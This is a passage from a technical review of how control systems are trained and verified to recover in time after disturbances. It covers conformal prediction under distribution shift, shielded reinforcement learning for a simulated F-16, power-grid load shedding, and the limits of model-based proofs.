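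The limit ε applies to whole trajectories, so small changes add up. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the random noise in an aircraft's altitude has a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in deployment. By our calculation, the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is about 0.07 for a single reading but about 0.7 for 105 independent readings. The distribution of prediction errors may shift much less than that, but the engineer needs evidence for a smaller ε.

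If some deployment data are available, an engineer can estimate the shift instead of assuming a limit on it. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to calibration trajectories that resemble those in deployment. Reweighting can't help with a disturbance absent from the calibration set, because there are no trajectories with that disturbance to reweight.

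### Training a policy to recover

The simplest way to train a network to recover is to reward it for being in φ. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) trained a policy to control the airspeed of a simulated F-16 through its throttle. The reward penalised speed errors and abrupt throttle changes, and included a bonus for every step with the speed within 5% of its target.

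A bonus like this depends only on the total time in φ, whereas a recovery requirement also depends on how that time is arranged. Suppose the speed is outside the band for 30 steps of a 60-second run with ten steps per second. Those steps could form one three-second excursion, two well-separated excursions of 1.5 seconds, or 30 single-step excursions half a second apart. The bonus is the same in all three cases, but with α = 2 and β = 1, only the run with two excursions meets the recovery requirement. To train directly on the requirement, the designer would also have to give the policy the duration of the current violation as an input, because the same speed error leaves one second to recover if the violation has lasted one second, but only 0.1 seconds if it has lasted 1.9.

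Beirami and Islam used STL during operation rather than in the reward. The speed had to stay in a narrow band around the target for the last few seconds of each run. They compared the policy alone with two "shields" that could change its commands. One limited how fast the throttle could move. The other used conformal prediction to forecast the speed and chose a throttle setting whose worst-case score was positive, or as high as possible.

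In a calm test, the target speed dropped from 500 to 450 feet per second. In the hardest stress test, the target jumped partway through the run, the aerodynamic model changed, and the sensors and throttle worked less well. The speed then had to be within 2% of its target for the last five seconds.

| Controller | Settling time, calm test | Successful runs, stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 2.3 s | 12 of 20 |
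| With throttle limiter | 4.7 s | 15 of 20 |
| With conformal shield | 6.3 s | 19 of 20 |

The conformal shield's advantage over the policy alone is unlikely to be chance, but its four-run lead over the throttle limiter could be. The conformal shield was also the slowest to settle. This did not affect its result because the requirement covers only the end of the run, but it would have failed the calm test under a five-second recovery deadline. Both shields had an average score of 0.017 under stress, so the average does not show how their failures differed.

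Beirami and Islam's method doesn't support their description of the result as a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift. They calibrated the predictor in normal conditions with δ = 0.3, so its error bound covers a single 0.1-second step with 70% probability. The stress test used a different aerodynamic model, and they treat widening the bound for such changes as optional. The 19 successes are evidence from simulation that the guarantee doesn't cover.

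Power-grid researchers have put recovery deadlines into training more directly. After a fault, a grid operator may have to disconnect some customers so that voltages recover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems* (2020) uses a reward that depends on the time since the fault, the voltages and the amount of power disconnected. In *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the policy receives the gap between each voltage and the level the recovery standard requires at that moment, which gives it information about time that a voltage reading alone lacks.

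A controller trained on a reward can still accept a late recovery in exchange for fewer disconnections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) notes that reinforcement learning usually can't guarantee safety, so it adds constraints or barrier functions and tests them in simulation on a standard 39-bus grid. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) goes further by enforcing STL requirements throughout training, which matters if the policy learns on a real machine.

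*Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) excludes "until" and nested operators such as "eventually always" so that it can convert formulas into barrier functions. This rules out both the resilience atom and stabilisation. A designer could still specify G[3,8] φ, which requires recovery by second 3 and safety until second 8. This is stricter than stabilisation, because a system that recovers before second 3 must then stay safe for more than five seconds.

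### Whether the model is good enough

A proof of timely recovery applies to one trained network, one set of initial states, and one model of the machine and its disturbances, so it no longer applies if the engineer retrains the network. The networks in the verification contest receive the state directly, so the proofs don't cover errors in a camera's distance estimates. The proofs also cover only what φ specifies. The quadrotor's requirement concerns only its height, so a drone that regained its height while drifting into a wall would satisfy it.

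A seemingly minor assumption about controller timing can reverse a verification result. Three tools proved that the pendulum returns in time when its controller acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that acts continuously, and it found a starting position from which the pendulum returns too late under the same network. An engineer who used the wrong timing model would have reached the wrong conclusion about the real device, even with no errors in the mathematics.

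Recovery suits Dalrymple and colleagues' guaranteed-safe AI proposal because, by their error bound, a slightly wrong model does little harm over a single short recovery. A designer can also allow for the error in advance. Ait Si and colleagues design controllers to tolerate as large a disturbance as possible, and the guarantee still holds if the modelling error acts like a disturbance within that tolerance. For a car in a crosswind, a designer could measure the error on a test track and check that it is within the tolerance.

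In *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems*, Bennis, Samarakoon and colleagues (2025) argue that robust design handles a predefined range of stresses, whereas designing for resilience means assuming that unforeseen events will occur. They call current methods for learning statistical world models "fundamentally limited in their scope". In their view, a system should detect when its model has become inadequate and revise it while running. They think models built on logic or dynamics could represent more unforeseen events, but acknowledge that nobody has developed scalable ways to learn them.

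Lindemann and colleagues also worry that a model may not capture the system well enough. They add that a system with a verified success probability of 0.99 can still produce a trajectory that fails, so they monitor each trajectory as it unfolds. If the system revises its model during operation, a proof about the old model doesn't carry over to a controller that uses the new one. The system would have to repeat the proof, possibly during the emergency, or fall back on a simpler controller that engineers have already verified.

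The sceptics' argument applies especially to recovery. A recovery starts after something has pushed the system out of its normal range, where engineers usually have the least data. The F-16 experiment had this weakness because its calibration data came from normal flight. A short recovery window limits how long a modelling error can accumulate, but it doesn't make the model accurate in unfamiliar conditions.

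Engineers can test a model and its assumed disturbances by checking whether real recoveries stay inside the computed reachable sets. A single recovery that leaves the sets shows that the model or the assumed disturbances are wrong. If 300 independent recoveries all stay inside, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of recoveries from similar disturbances would leave. A car maker can run that many trials by pushing a test vehicle out of its lane, but a grid operator can't cause 300 major faults and has to rely on simulators and records of past emergencies.
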